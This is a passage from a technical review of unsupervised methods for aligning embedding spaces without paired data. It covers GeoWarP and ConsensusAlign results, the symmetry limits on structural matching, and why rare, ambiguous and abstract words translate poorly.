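The better solver made most of the difference for text encoders, but the final refinement step mattered more for images and captions. The first map between DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B had a FOSCTTM of 0.076, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Refining it with mini-vec2vec's procedure lowered this to 0.046, and GeoWarP's own refinement lowered it to 0.020.

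Schnaus and colleagues tested all 21 combinations of seven image encoders and three text encoders. The average FOSCTTM (the fraction of samples closer than the true match) was 0.154 for GeoWarP and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, and GeoWarP did better on 17 of the 21 combinations. CLIP scored 0.0006. With 40,504 test images, an average of about 6,200 wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one for GeoWarP, 9,000 for mini-vec2vec and 24 for CLIP.

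The map did not depend on the images and captions both coming from COCO. When Schnaus and colleagues combined COCO images with longer captions from another dataset, the average rose to 0.236. Most of the increase came from one of the three text encoders, which handles long captions badly.

### What a coarse alignment gets right

A map can be useful for classification even if it ranks thousands of wrong captions ahead of the right one. To classify an image, GeoWarP translates its embedding into the text space and picks the nearest class description. On average over the 21 combinations, this classified 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The right class was among the five nearest for 30.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 26.5% of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 5% for guessing on both.

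The captions that GeoWarP retrieves for a photograph tend to match the type of scene and the main kind of object, but not the details. Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs alone to produce images from DINOv2 embeddings, then gave it caption embeddings translated into the DINOv2 space. The resulting pictures also usually showed the right sort of scene but often lacked the finer details. A second model answered questions about each caption from the generated picture. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 24% for pictures made with an arbitrary map and 87% for the real photographs.

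Image and text encoders seem to agree mainly about broad categories. Schnaus and colleagues found that similarities between cluster centres matched much better across the two spaces than similarities between items in the same cluster. The ten directions in which the embeddings vary most accounted for most of the agreement. A rotation can't recover fine distinctions that the two encoders represent differently.

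Even so, finding the coarse map without pairs saves much labelling. For DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, the existing methods that depend on known pairs needed 100 to 500 pairs to match the result GeoWarP achieved without any, except for one method that did not match it with 1,000.

### How well CKA predicts success

Computing CKA requires true pairs, but CKA is a good predictor of how well GeoWarP can align two spaces without them. Across the combinations of image encoder, text encoder and caption dataset, CKA explained 73% of the variance in FOSCTTM. Schnaus and colleagues then tried 14 pairs of data types, mostly from the sciences, and CKA explained 69% of the variance there. The table shows a selection.

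| Data | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins of cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Human and mouse gene activity | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Kidney tumour images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Tissue images and CT scans | 0.05 | 0.49 |
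| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

A low CKA reliably predicted poor results, as all six pairs with a value of 0.25 or less stayed close to chance. A high CKA was a less reliable predictor, since the brain scans and the kidney tumours have the same CKA but very different results.

### ConsensusAlign: pooling the encoders first

The average of 0.154 combines good maps with bad ones. *From Pairwise to Collective* reran GeoWarP on the same 21 combinations with five random seeds each. Of the 105 fits, 68 failed, meaning their FOSCTTM exceeded 0.05. Running four shorter searches and keeping the one with the best objective value still left 65 failures.

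The paper's own method, ConsensusAlign (November 2026), draws on information that a search between two encoders ignores. Anyone can run several image encoders on the same images and several text encoders on the same texts. Within each medium, it is then known exactly which vectors belong together, and only the link between images and texts is missing. The method has four steps:

1. Join each image's seven vectors end to end, and compress the result to 768 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Do the same with each text's three vectors.
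2. Fit one orthogonal map between the pooled image space and the pooled text space, using GeoWarP's procedure.
3. Use Procrustes to fit a map between each encoder's own space and the pool for its medium. This is an ordinary paired fit, since the items are known.
4. Combine the maps. An image vector goes into the image pool, across to the text pool, and from there into the space of any of the text encoders.

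The combination is a single matrix, so translating a new image requires only the encoder that embeds it. Fitting all 21 maps took about 36 minutes on a processor, as long as GeoWarP takes to fit one.

Pooling helps because it makes the two spaces more alike. Before compression, the dot product of two pooled vectors is the average of the dot products in the individual encoders, so some of each encoder's peculiarities should cancel out. The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the individual pairs.

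The next table compares the methods on COCO. Its last two columns use 12 of the 21 combinations. One gives the share of photographs in another dataset, Flickr30k, for which a correct caption ranked first among 5,000, and the other gives the average accuracy on ten classification datasets.

| Method | Mean FOSCTTM | Failed fits | Correct caption first | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
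| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 of 105 | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Procrustes on 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 36.0% | 24.7% |

ConsensusAlign closes most of the gap between GeoWarP and a fit on true pairs. The last row also shows how much any rotation can achieve with these encoders. Even a rotation fit on more than 41,000 known pairs ranked a correct caption first only about a third of the time.

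Even on the same pooled spaces, vec2vec failed in all 105 cases and mini-vec2vec failed in 94 of them. The choice of encoders also matters. When the collection grew to 11 image and 13 text encoders, two of the additions disagreed strongly with the rest, and some fits collapsed. Giving less weight to encoders that disagreed with the others prevented the collapses, but the result (0.0126) was slightly worse than with the original ten encoders (0.0099).

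### From Chinese sentences to X-rays

The team also tried ConsensusAlign on English and Chinese transcripts of TED talks, with five sentence encoders per language. Again, the training data never included both a sentence and its translation. The table gives the FOSCTTM for this and two harder cases.

| Data | One pair of encoders at a time | ConsensusAlign | Procrustes on true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
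| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Radiology images and text | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and text | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.056 |

For English and Chinese, pooling did almost as well as fitting on true pairs. In one run, it ranked the correct Chinese sentence first 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the paired fit. The word-vector methods of 2017 and 2018 did worst on such distant languages, although they had to match single words and used one set of vectors per language.

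For radiology and molecules, by contrast, the paired fits did far better than chance, so orthogonal maps that recover much of the correspondence exist. The unpaired search did not find them, and more searching would not have helped, because the wrong maps scored higher on its objective (a later section explains how this can happen).

Small datasets caused a different kind of failure. On two collections of detailed captions with about 8,000 and 15,000 images, ConsensusAlign scored 0.36 and 0.31. When the team reused the link between the pools learned on COCO and refitted only the maps between the encoders and the pools, both scores improved to about 0.015. The encoders could therefore be aligned well, but the small datasets did not contain enough information to find the link from scratch.

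### When theory predicts a rotation

All these methods look for a map that is at least close to a rotation. The theorem of Balestriero and LeCun from the first section gives conditions under which such a map should exist. Under those conditions, every image g₁(z) and every text g₂(z) is a complete record of the state of the world z. The image encoder f₁ therefore computes f₁(g₁(z)), and the text encoder f₂ computes f₂(g₂(z)). The proof uses the fact that, as functions of z, both solve the same optimisation problem, whose solution is unique up to rotation.

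In practice, the training pairs differ. Let K₁ and K₂ be normalised tables of how often the training pairs in each medium connect any two states. For one type of training loss, Balestriero and LeCun prove that after the best rotation

root-mean-square distance ≤ (2√2/δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖

where δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue of K₂ that the embedding uses and the next one. The bound is loose. In 300 small simulated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of it.

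Alignment therefore depends heavily on what the encoder treats as a pair. Balestriero and LeCun call two separate observations of a scene, such as two people's captions of one photograph, "good views". "Bad views" are two altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph or one sentence with different words hidden. Two crops share the camera angle and lighting, so the encoder may use some of its dimensions to represent these properties. Captions don't contain that information, so no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in the text space.

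### Separately and jointly trained encoders

The rotational relation in DuoJEPA was much weaker when Gokmen and colleagues trained the encoders without the translation objective. They measured this with one encoder for optical satellite images and another for radar images of the same places, fitting a scaled rotation on 8,000 pairs and looking for each image's partner among 4,000 candidates.

With joint training, the partner was among the ten nearest candidates about 70% of the time. With separate training, the figure was 7% in one direction and 11% in the other. Guessing would give 0.25%, so the separately trained encoders shared some structure. An unrestricted linear map found the partner in 28% to 32% of cases, which means much of the relationship between the encoders was linear but not a rotation.

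This does not contradict the theorem, because the satellite encoders learned from crops of single images. These are bad views, for which the theory only limits how large the mismatch can be. The comparison also rests on one control run, in which another training setting was ten times higher than in the jointly trained model. The result on COCO was more favourable, with a Procrustes fit between separately trained image and text encoders reaching a FOSCTTM of 0.004. Those encoders were trained on far more data than the satellite encoders, which may explain part of the difference.

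Balestriero and LeCun tested the effect of good views. They trained three small text encoders on the same captions and fitted a rotation from DINOv2 to each, using about 1,000 pairs. The encoder trained on different captions of the same photograph ranked the correct caption first for 24.6% of 1,000 test images. Training on altered copies of one caption gave 13.3%, and training to predict the next word gave 11.8%.

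They then ran GeoWarP, which needs no pairs, with larger text encoders that had learned from the texts of 940 million web images.

| Text encoder, aligned with DINOv2 | FOSCTTM on COCO | ImageNet-100, right class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Good views, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 64.4% |
| Bad views, 109 million parameters | 0.026 | 46.7% |
| Next-word prediction, 109 million parameters | 0.287 | 20.3% |
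| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 68.7% |

On COCO, bad views did nearly as well as good views on FOSCTTM, but not on classification. The difference was much larger on Flickr30k, where GeoWarP had only about 15,000 images and the captions of 15,000 others. With the good-view encoder, the correct caption ranked first for an average of 16.4% of 1,000 test images, though results varied widely between runs. No other text encoder, including CLIP's, exceeded 0.3%.

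The good-view encoder never processed an image, but its training depended partly on paired data. It used labels showing which texts described the same image, and an image-captioning model that processes images with CLIP wrote most of those texts. An encoder trained on several people's descriptions of the same scenes would be a cleaner test. The small Flickr encoders were trained this way, but their scores above come from rotations fitted on known pairs.

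## When does structure alone determine the correct matching?

Methods for unpaired translation search for the map between two spaces that best matches their structure, which works only if that map is also the correct one. For the radiology images and molecules in the previous section, wrong maps scored higher than the correct one. Even a perfect structural match can be wrong, because a symmetric set of items can be mapped onto itself in more than one way without changing its structure.

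### Four seasons at the corners of a square

Suppose an English model places spring, summer, autumn and winter, in that order, at the corners of a square, with neighbouring seasons 2 apart and opposite seasons 2.83 apart. An Italian model has the same square, with *primavera*, *estate*, *autunno* and *inverno* at its corners. There are 24 ways to match the words one to one. The error of a matching is the sum, over all ordered pairs of seasons, of the squared difference between their distance in English and the distance between their Italian matches.

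The correct matching has an error of 0, but so does the matching that moves every season one step on, from spring to *estate*, summer to *autunno* and so on. Eight matchings have zero error, one for each of the square's four rotations and four reflections. The other 16 turn some opposite seasons into neighbours, and each has an error of 5.49. The distances are therefore enough to identify which seasons are opposites, but not to match each season to its Italian name.

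Now add a fifth concept, harvest, at these distances from the seasons:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 3.61 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In an exact fit, harvest can only match its own translation, because every season has two concepts at distance 2 and harvest has none. An exact fit also preserves each season's distance from harvest. These four distances are all different, so only the correct matching, out of 120 possible ones, fits exactly.

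Harvest leaves only one matching because it lies on none of the square's four axes of symmetry, which are the two diagonals and the two lines through the midpoints of opposite sides. If the fifth concept were "heat", on the diagonal through summer and winter, it would be equally far from spring and autumn. Swapping those two would then preserve every distance, so two matchings would fit. If the fifth concept were at the centre of the square, all eight matchings would still fit.

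### Automorphisms limit every matching

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the general rule. Let D be the table of distances between the items in one space, and D′ the table for the other. An automorphism of D is a relabelling σ of the items that leaves every pairwise distance unchanged, so that D_σ(i)σ(j) = Dᵢⱼ for all i and j. The square has eight automorphisms, counting the one that changes nothing. The error of a matching π is

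L(π) = Σᵢⱼ (Dᵢⱼ − D′_π(i)π(j))²

which is the Gromov-Wasserstein objective for one-to-one matchings. The theorem is that L(π∘σ) = L(π) for every matching π and every automorphism σ of D, where π∘σ means relabelling by σ and then matching by π. The proof takes three lines:

L(π∘σ) = Σᵢⱼ (Dᵢⱼ − D′_π(σ(i))π(σ(j)))²
= Σᵢⱼ (D_σ(i)σ(j) − D′_π(σ(i))π(σ(j)))²
= Σₖₗ (Dₖₗ − D′_π(k)π(l))² = L(π)

The second line uses the definition of an automorphism. The third line substitutes k for σ(i) and l for σ(j), which run through all the items just as i and j do.

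The theorem assumes nothing about D′, so it holds however noisy the second space is. At best, distances can identify the correct matching up to an automorphism of D. If the two spaces have exactly the same distances, every perfect matching differs from the correct one by an automorphism, because going from English to Italian by the perfect matching and back by the correct one preserves every distance. There are then exactly as many perfect matchings as automorphisms.

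### Nine colours on a ring

Xu and Kanan tested the theorem on colours, where the symmetry can be exact. A brain-imaging study had used nine fully saturated hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. In the HSV colour model, which treats hue as an angle, these colours form a regular nine-sided polygon with 18 automorphisms.

On a simulated ring, searching longer, with 320 random restarts instead of 5, barely reduced the average displacement (how far the chosen matches lie from the right ones), from 0.638 to 0.623. With the same noise, the same algorithm found the correct matching for nine irregularly placed points at every number of restarts.

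Adding colours does not help either if they lie on the same ring. Xu and Kanan measured this with their "catastrophic cost", the smallest misfit of any relabelling that moves at least half the items by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. It stayed at exactly zero as the number of evenly spaced hues rose from 6 to 72. Varying the saturation and brightness of nine colours raised it to about 0.2.

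They then showed different sets of nine colours to 12 vision models and took 93 representations from the models' layers. They split the units of each representation in half and matched the colours between the halves without labels. Catastrophic failures made up 75.3% of the matchings with evenly spaced hues, 15.1% with randomly chosen colours, and 2.2% with colours chosen for a high catastrophic cost under standard colour models. Most of the improvement therefore came from not using evenly spaced hues.

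None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric on the ring colours, so approximate symmetry was evidently enough to cause matching failures. These occurred even between two halves of the same layer, which should be much more alike than two separate models. Slight irregularity may not prevent these failures. In a similar test with twelve evenly spaced stripe orientations, shifting the orientations slightly at random did not improve the matching, but using a clearly uneven set reduced catastrophic failures from 51.6% to 19.4%.

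People's judgements of the nine hues were easier to match. With enough restarts, Xu and Kanan recovered the correct matching every time, because people do not perceive the hues as a perfect ring. Rotating the colours by one step produced a misfit of 0.26 in the human data, compared with at most 0.003 in the HSV model.

Xu and Kanan do not claim that alignment is at risk in general. Exact symmetries arise when an experimenter builds a regular set, but an irregular set of meanings may have none. For 200 everyday objects, placed according to human similarity judgements, they found a catastrophic cost of 0.224. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the random colours had a similar cost, 0.175, and still failed 15% of the time, and the search could have missed a low-cost relabelling. They have not tested sets of texts or natural images.

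*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) also shows that networks can encode symmetric inputs in functionally equivalent ways and still have different similarity tables. A poor structural fit therefore does not prove that two networks represent different things.

### Matching human colour judgements

A study with a larger set of colours had already shown that similar distance tables do not guarantee a good matching. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) asked 426 people with typical colour vision to rate how different two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. They compared the average ratings with five other tables of differences. Two came from language models that rated the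 colours from their hexadecimal codes, two from the colour models RGB and LAB, and one from 257 people with red-green colour blindness.

For each comparison, they computed the correlation between the two tables with the colours correctly labelled. They then removed the labels, ran a Gromov-Wasserstein search many times and kept the solution with the lowest objective value.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
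|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour model | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour model | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1.1% |

LAB's correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's, but its colours could not be matched. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but a higher matching rate, and its wrong matches were mostly to similar colours. A correlation depends on all the distances together, so agreement about broad groups of colours can make it high even where the finer structure differs.

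### Swapping near-duplicates

When Xu and Kanan matched human judgements of the 93 colours, every run swapped at least one pair of nearly identical shades, regardless of the number of restarts. But with more restarts, the average displacement fell from 0.155 to 0.052, and no run failed catastrophically. By contrast, rotating the ring puts every colour in the wrong place.

Such local swaps are hard to avoid because they can increase the error very little. Suppose the two spaces agree exactly and items a and b are a small distance ε apart. By the triangle inequality, swapping a and b changes the distance from either to a third item by at most ε. With N items, the swap affects 4(N − 2) terms of the sum, so the error rises from 0 to at most 4(N − 2)ε², which is less than 4ε²/N when averaged over all N² terms. Slight disagreement between the spaces can easily outweigh this increase. Larger collections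 tend to contain more near-duplicates, so they can have more of these near-ties even when the space as a whole has no symmetry.

The harm depends on the meaning. Swapping "sofa" and "couch" hardly matters. But "rise" and "fall" also occur in similar contexts (prices do both), so training on context tends to place them close together, and swapping them reverses the meaning of a sentence. A distance-based score treats both swaps as small errors. One wrong pair has little effect on a rotation fitted to thousands of items, so a map may still separate words that a matching has confused, provided both models represent the difference between them in a consistent way. (A later section considers whether an agent could cause such swaps deliberately.)

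### Wrong matchings that score above the true one

So far the correct matching has always had the best possible score, though sometimes tied with other matchings. When the two spaces differ, a wrong matching can score strictly better. With this objective mismatch, a better search finds the wrong matching more reliably.

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, call these cases misleading mappings. To study how children might learn words without being told what each one refers to, they built one set of concept vectors from web text and another from the labels that occur together in about nine million photographs. They scored each matching by the correlation between the two sets' similarity tables. If the text vectors for "fox" and "rabbit" were swapped, for instance, the highest-scoring matching would attach the word "fox" to pictures of rabbits.

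Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher, rather than searching for the best matching.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With ten concepts, each has only nine similarities to identify it, and chance differences between the two systems can easily obscure the correct matching. Each of 300 concepts has 299 similarities, which is one reason to expect large vocabularies to be easier to align than small ones, as long as the search can handle that many concepts. The same effect may explain why mini-vec2vec failed less often between GTR and GTE with 30 clusters than with 20.

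Even a correlation of 0.98 does not guarantee that the top-scoring matching is correct. An optimiser searches 300! possible matchings for the single best score, and a sample of this size could miss a few incorrect matchings that score near the top. Many of these probably contain only small errors, since exchanging two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups.

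Adding a third set of vectors, based on sounds, also helped. Roads and Love measured this with alignment strength, which is 1 when no wrong matching beats the true one and 0 when all of them do. Alignment strength rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for ten concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 for 59 concepts. Pooling several encoders helps ConsensusAlign for a similar reason.

If some true pairs are available, comparing the score of the true matching with that of the matching found can show why a search went wrong. If the true matching scores better, the problem is a search failure, and if it scores worse, the problem is an objective mismatch. If the scores are equal, the likely cause is a symmetry.

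### Why cycle consistency cannot remove a symmetry

The theorem above concerns matchings between fixed lists. Systems like vec2vec instead learn a map, using an adversarial loss and a cycle-consistency loss. CycleGAN, a 2017 system for translating between kinds of images, such as photographs and paintings, introduced this combination. If the data has a symmetry, neither loss can rule out a map that applies the correct translation followed by that symmetry.

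Let F be the correct map from the first space to the second, and G its inverse. Let s be an invertible map from the first space to itself that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Now replace F and G with

F̃(x) = F(s(x)) and G̃(y) = s⁻¹(G(y))

- **Distribution:** s(x) has the same distribution as x, so F(s(x)) has the same distribution as F(x), which is the correct one. The same argument works for G̃, because s⁻¹ also preserves the distribution.
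- **Cycle:** G̃(F̃(x)) = s⁻¹(G(F(s(x)))) = s⁻¹(s(x)) = x, and F̃(G̃(y)) = F(s(s⁻¹(G(y)))) = F(G(y)) = y.

Both losses are still at their minimum, even if s moves almost everything and F̃ therefore translates almost everything wrongly. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove this in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such symmetry.

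They also showed that networks learn these wrong solutions in practice. They trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection, so the natural solution was to leave every image unchanged. CycleGAN tended to permute the digits instead, such as by swapping 2s and 6s. A common remedy is to penalize changes to the input, but this requires both sides to use the same coordinates, and separately trained encoders do not.

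Vec2vec's dot-product loss rules out every symmetry that changes the similarities between vectors, but it cannot rule out a rotation that leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged. If we put such a rotation s before the first input adapter and s⁻¹ after the first output adapter, the reconstruction loss stays the same because s⁻¹ undoes s. The dot-product loss also stays the same on average because s preserves both the dot products and the distribution.

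Symmetries of a distribution are very common if the map can take any form. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that every continuous, everywhere positive distribution on a region without holes has at least one symmetry besides the identity. In their simplest example, the map x → 2μ − x reflects a bell curve around its mean μ and leaves the curve unchanged. Someone who tried to learn the conversion from centimetres to inches from two unpaired lists of heights could therefore learn a map that fits the distribution perfectly but converts tall heights into short ones.

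Most of these symmetries bend or stretch the space, so restricting the map to rotations excludes them. If the embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, every rotation would fit, and the restriction wouldn't identify the right one. But real embeddings are distributed irregularly, and mini-vec2vec's high accuracy suggests that for the five text encoders, no wrong rotation fits as well as the right one.

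### Goldwasser's theory of unsupervised translation

These results show how translation without pairs can fail, but not how much structure it needs to succeed. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which it succeeds. The translator has texts in the source language and a model of which sentences are plausible in the target language. It chooses the translation rule that makes the translated texts most plausible overall.

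They illustrate this with statements about which animals eat which. The English texts include "sharks eat sharks" and "sharks eat salmon", and the Welsh texts include *bwytaodd siarc siarc* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark", and *eog* is then "salmon". The fact that sharks eat sharks makes the structure asymmetric, as harvest does for the seasons.

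Their first mathematical model turns such facts into random networks. The target language has n concepts, each with d links on average, and the source language has r of these concepts. A parameter α between 0 and 1 measures how far the two languages agree about the links. After m source sentences, the share of wrong translations is, with at least 99% probability, at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

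Only the second term shrinks as m grows, so some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited text, for example when the networks contain several identical triangles. More links per concept reduce this ambiguity, so a richer language can be matched with less agreement. If α falls by half, d must be four times as large to keep the first term the same.

A second model assumes nothing about the structure of the source language. Instead, a random fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages. If there are |Θ| possible translators and |T| possible source texts, the error is at most a constant times

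log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

The numerator is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify one translator. Simple families of translators, such as rotations, therefore need less text than complicated ones.

Both bounds show only that the data contain enough information to find the translator, which could still take an impractical amount of computing. The experiments used small artificial languages, with ten concepts in the first model. Goldwasser and colleagues also worry that success could be hard to judge, because two parties could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural.

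### What breaks a tie

The simplest remedy is irregular data, as with harvest in the seasons example. When the items are fixed, extra information about them can help. *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (Demetci, Redko and colleagues, 2023) matched handwritten digits from two collections with different image sizes. Matching by distances alone often confused 6 with 2, because a 2 can look like a mirrored 6. Adding a term that matches pixels across the two collections reduced these errors.

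Unlike pixel positions, embedding coordinates have no fixed meaning, so useful features would have to come from elsewhere, such as dates or document lengths stored with the vectors. These features must also differ between the items that a symmetry exchanges. For example, knowing that each season lasts three months would not help tell the seasons apart.

Labels for groups of items can decide between equally good matchings without identifying any individual pair. In the example of heights, suppose both lists mark who is an adult and who is a ten-year-old, with averages of 170 and 140 centimetres. Reflecting the heights around 170 preserves the adults' distribution but moves the average child from 140 to 200 centimetres. Shrestha and Fu match each group separately, and prove that the correct map is the only solution if the groups' distributions differ enough. When digits were translated into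 digits rotated by 90 degrees, the average perceptual distance from the correct image was 0.11 with labels for the ten digits and 0.25 to 0.34 for methods without labels. A follow-up, *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), notes that two groups can be enough.

An anchor excludes every symmetry that moves it. If spring is known to match *primavera*, two of the eight matchings remain, because summer and winter can still be swapped. Adding autumn as a second anchor changes nothing, because autumn is diagonally opposite spring and the swap leaves it in place. Adding summer instead leaves only the correct matching.

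A single anchor can be enough if the assumption about the map is strong enough. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) assume that each input coordinate affects only a few output coordinates, in a pattern that singles out each input. If the map must also match the two distributions, only a finite number of maps are possible, and one randomly drawn anchor rules out all the wrong ones with probability one. In a two-dimensional test, one anchor reduced the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. To translate outlines into photographs of shoes, they used ten anchors, because real images satisfy the assumption only approximately and training does not find the exact optimum.

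The assumption does not suit separately trained text encoders, because a typical rotation between their spaces makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate. The number of anchors these encoders need depends on which rotations the unpaired data cannot rule out. If the embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, matching them would require about as many anchors as there are dimensions, but an irregular cloud may need none.

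## Why does translation fail on rare words, abstract concepts and mismatched training data?

A translation can fail even when only one matching fits the structure of two spaces. The vectors may be unreliable, the two languages may group meanings differently, or the search may miss the right map. A map fitted on known pairs helps tell these causes apart, because where it also fails, a better search cannot help. Most of the evidence comes from word vectors, since researchers can use a dictionary to check exactly which words a map gets wrong.

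### Rare words have noisy vectors

If a word occurs five times in the training text and word2vec uses five neighbours on either side, the word's vector depends on only about 50 neighbouring words, which would be different in another text.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a word's vector in each space is an ideal vector of length 1 plus a random error of length e. In many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the ideal vector, so even a perfect map gives the two vectors a cosine of only about

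1 / (1 + e²)

If the errors average out over n occurrences, e² is proportional to 1/n. If a word that occurs 1,000 times has a cosine of 0.91, then a word that occurs 100 times has a cosine of 0.50, and one that occurs 10 times has a cosine of 0.09.

Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, measured the loss of accuracy on real words. They built 40 dictionaries between related Slavic or Romance languages, covering most grammatical forms of each word, and used known translations to fit the maps. From Catalan to Portuguese, accuracy was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. Because the languages are closely related and the maps were fitted with known translations, most of this drop must come from the rare words' vectors.

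Many rare words are unusual forms of common ones. Translation accuracy from French to Spanish was 57% for singular nouns, 35% for third-person plural verbs in the future tense, and 1.5% for plural commands. The vectors came from Wikipedia, where commands are scarce. French also uses one form, *parlez*, for both "you speak" and "speak!", while Spanish uses two. Czarnowska and colleagues suspect that such shared forms make the vectors worse.

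They then made the task easier by limiting the candidates to forms of the correct word. French-to-Spanish accuracy rose from 48% to 78%, so the map still produced the wrong form about a fifth of the time. The fastText vectors they used are based partly on a word's letter sequences, so the vector for a rare form can include information from more common forms of the same word. Forms that never occurred in the training text get their vectors from letter sequences alone. Including those forms lowered accuracy from 48% to 27% on the original task and from 78% to 48% on the easier one.

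Rarity can also push vectors in a particular direction, depending on the training algorithm. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018), Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compare five algorithms. GloVe, which learns from how often words occur together, gives rare words vectors that point away from the average vector. FastText has a similar bias, but a method based on singular value decomposition shows no clear frequency effect. If only one of the two spaces has a frequency effect, a rotation cannot remove it.

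### Words with several meanings

A system that stores one vector per word has to average the word's meanings, so the vector for "crane" would lie somewhere between the vectors for the bird and the building machine. If a word has k equally common meanings with perpendicular vectors of the same length, the average has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, or 0.71 for two meanings and 0.50 for four.

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this by translating from images to words. They represented each concept by the average embedding of at least 100 photographs, and its name by the average of a language model's representations of that name in different Wikipedia sentences. They fitted a Procrustes map on 70% of the concepts, then used it to find the names of the rest among 79,059 words and phrases.

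The best combination was the image classifier ResNet152 with OPT-30B, a language model from Meta. The right name was among the 100 nearest 64% of the time and was the nearest about 5% of the time. The table shows how the top-100 figure (in per cent) varied with four properties of the concept or its name. "Spread" is the average cosine distance between the representations of a concept's photographs, or of its name in different sentences.

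| Property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings (1, 2–3, 4 or more) | 57.2 | 39.6 | 25.4 |
| Spread of the name's representations | 67.6 | 65.1 | 43.7 |
| Spread of the photographs | 70.5 | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Frequency of the name | 64.0 | 56.1 | 24.7 |

In the last row, the rarest names did best, which seems to contradict Czarnowska and colleagues. Common words tend to have more meanings, which probably explains much of the difference, but Li and colleagues did not compare common and rare names with the same number of meanings. The "rare" names also weren't extremely rare. Each had to appear at least five times in Wikipedia, and the language model was trained on far more text than Wikipedia. So rarity does harm when it leaves a vector poorly estimated, which a large model can often avoid.

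A word with several meanings isn't necessarily a problem if both spaces mix those meanings in the same proportions. Two sets of English vectors trained on similar text will place "crane" at the same point between birds and machines. The proportions differ when one space is trained on photographs of birds, or when one is trained on text about construction and the other on text about wildlife.

### Abstract and culture-bound concepts

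We might expect concrete words to translate better than abstract ones, since people everywhere can see the same chairs and dogs. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) supports this. It compares how words are organised in the Wikipedias of 35 languages, and in 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. Concrete meanings varied less across languages than abstract ones, and all meanings varied more between peoples who are further apart geographically or culturally.

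Some abstract words align very well. *Cultural influences on word meanings* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the semantic neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Numbers, quantities and kinship terms aligned best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well, although many of them are concrete.

Thompson and colleagues point out that the domains that align best across languages, such as numbers and kinship, have a lot of internal structure. "Seven" always comes between "six" and "eight", and a grandmother is always a parent's mother. The neighbours of a word for a food or a tool depend more on what people eat the food with or use the tool for. A translator may therefore do better on "twelve" than on "bread", and abstractness alone is a poor guide to which words will fail.

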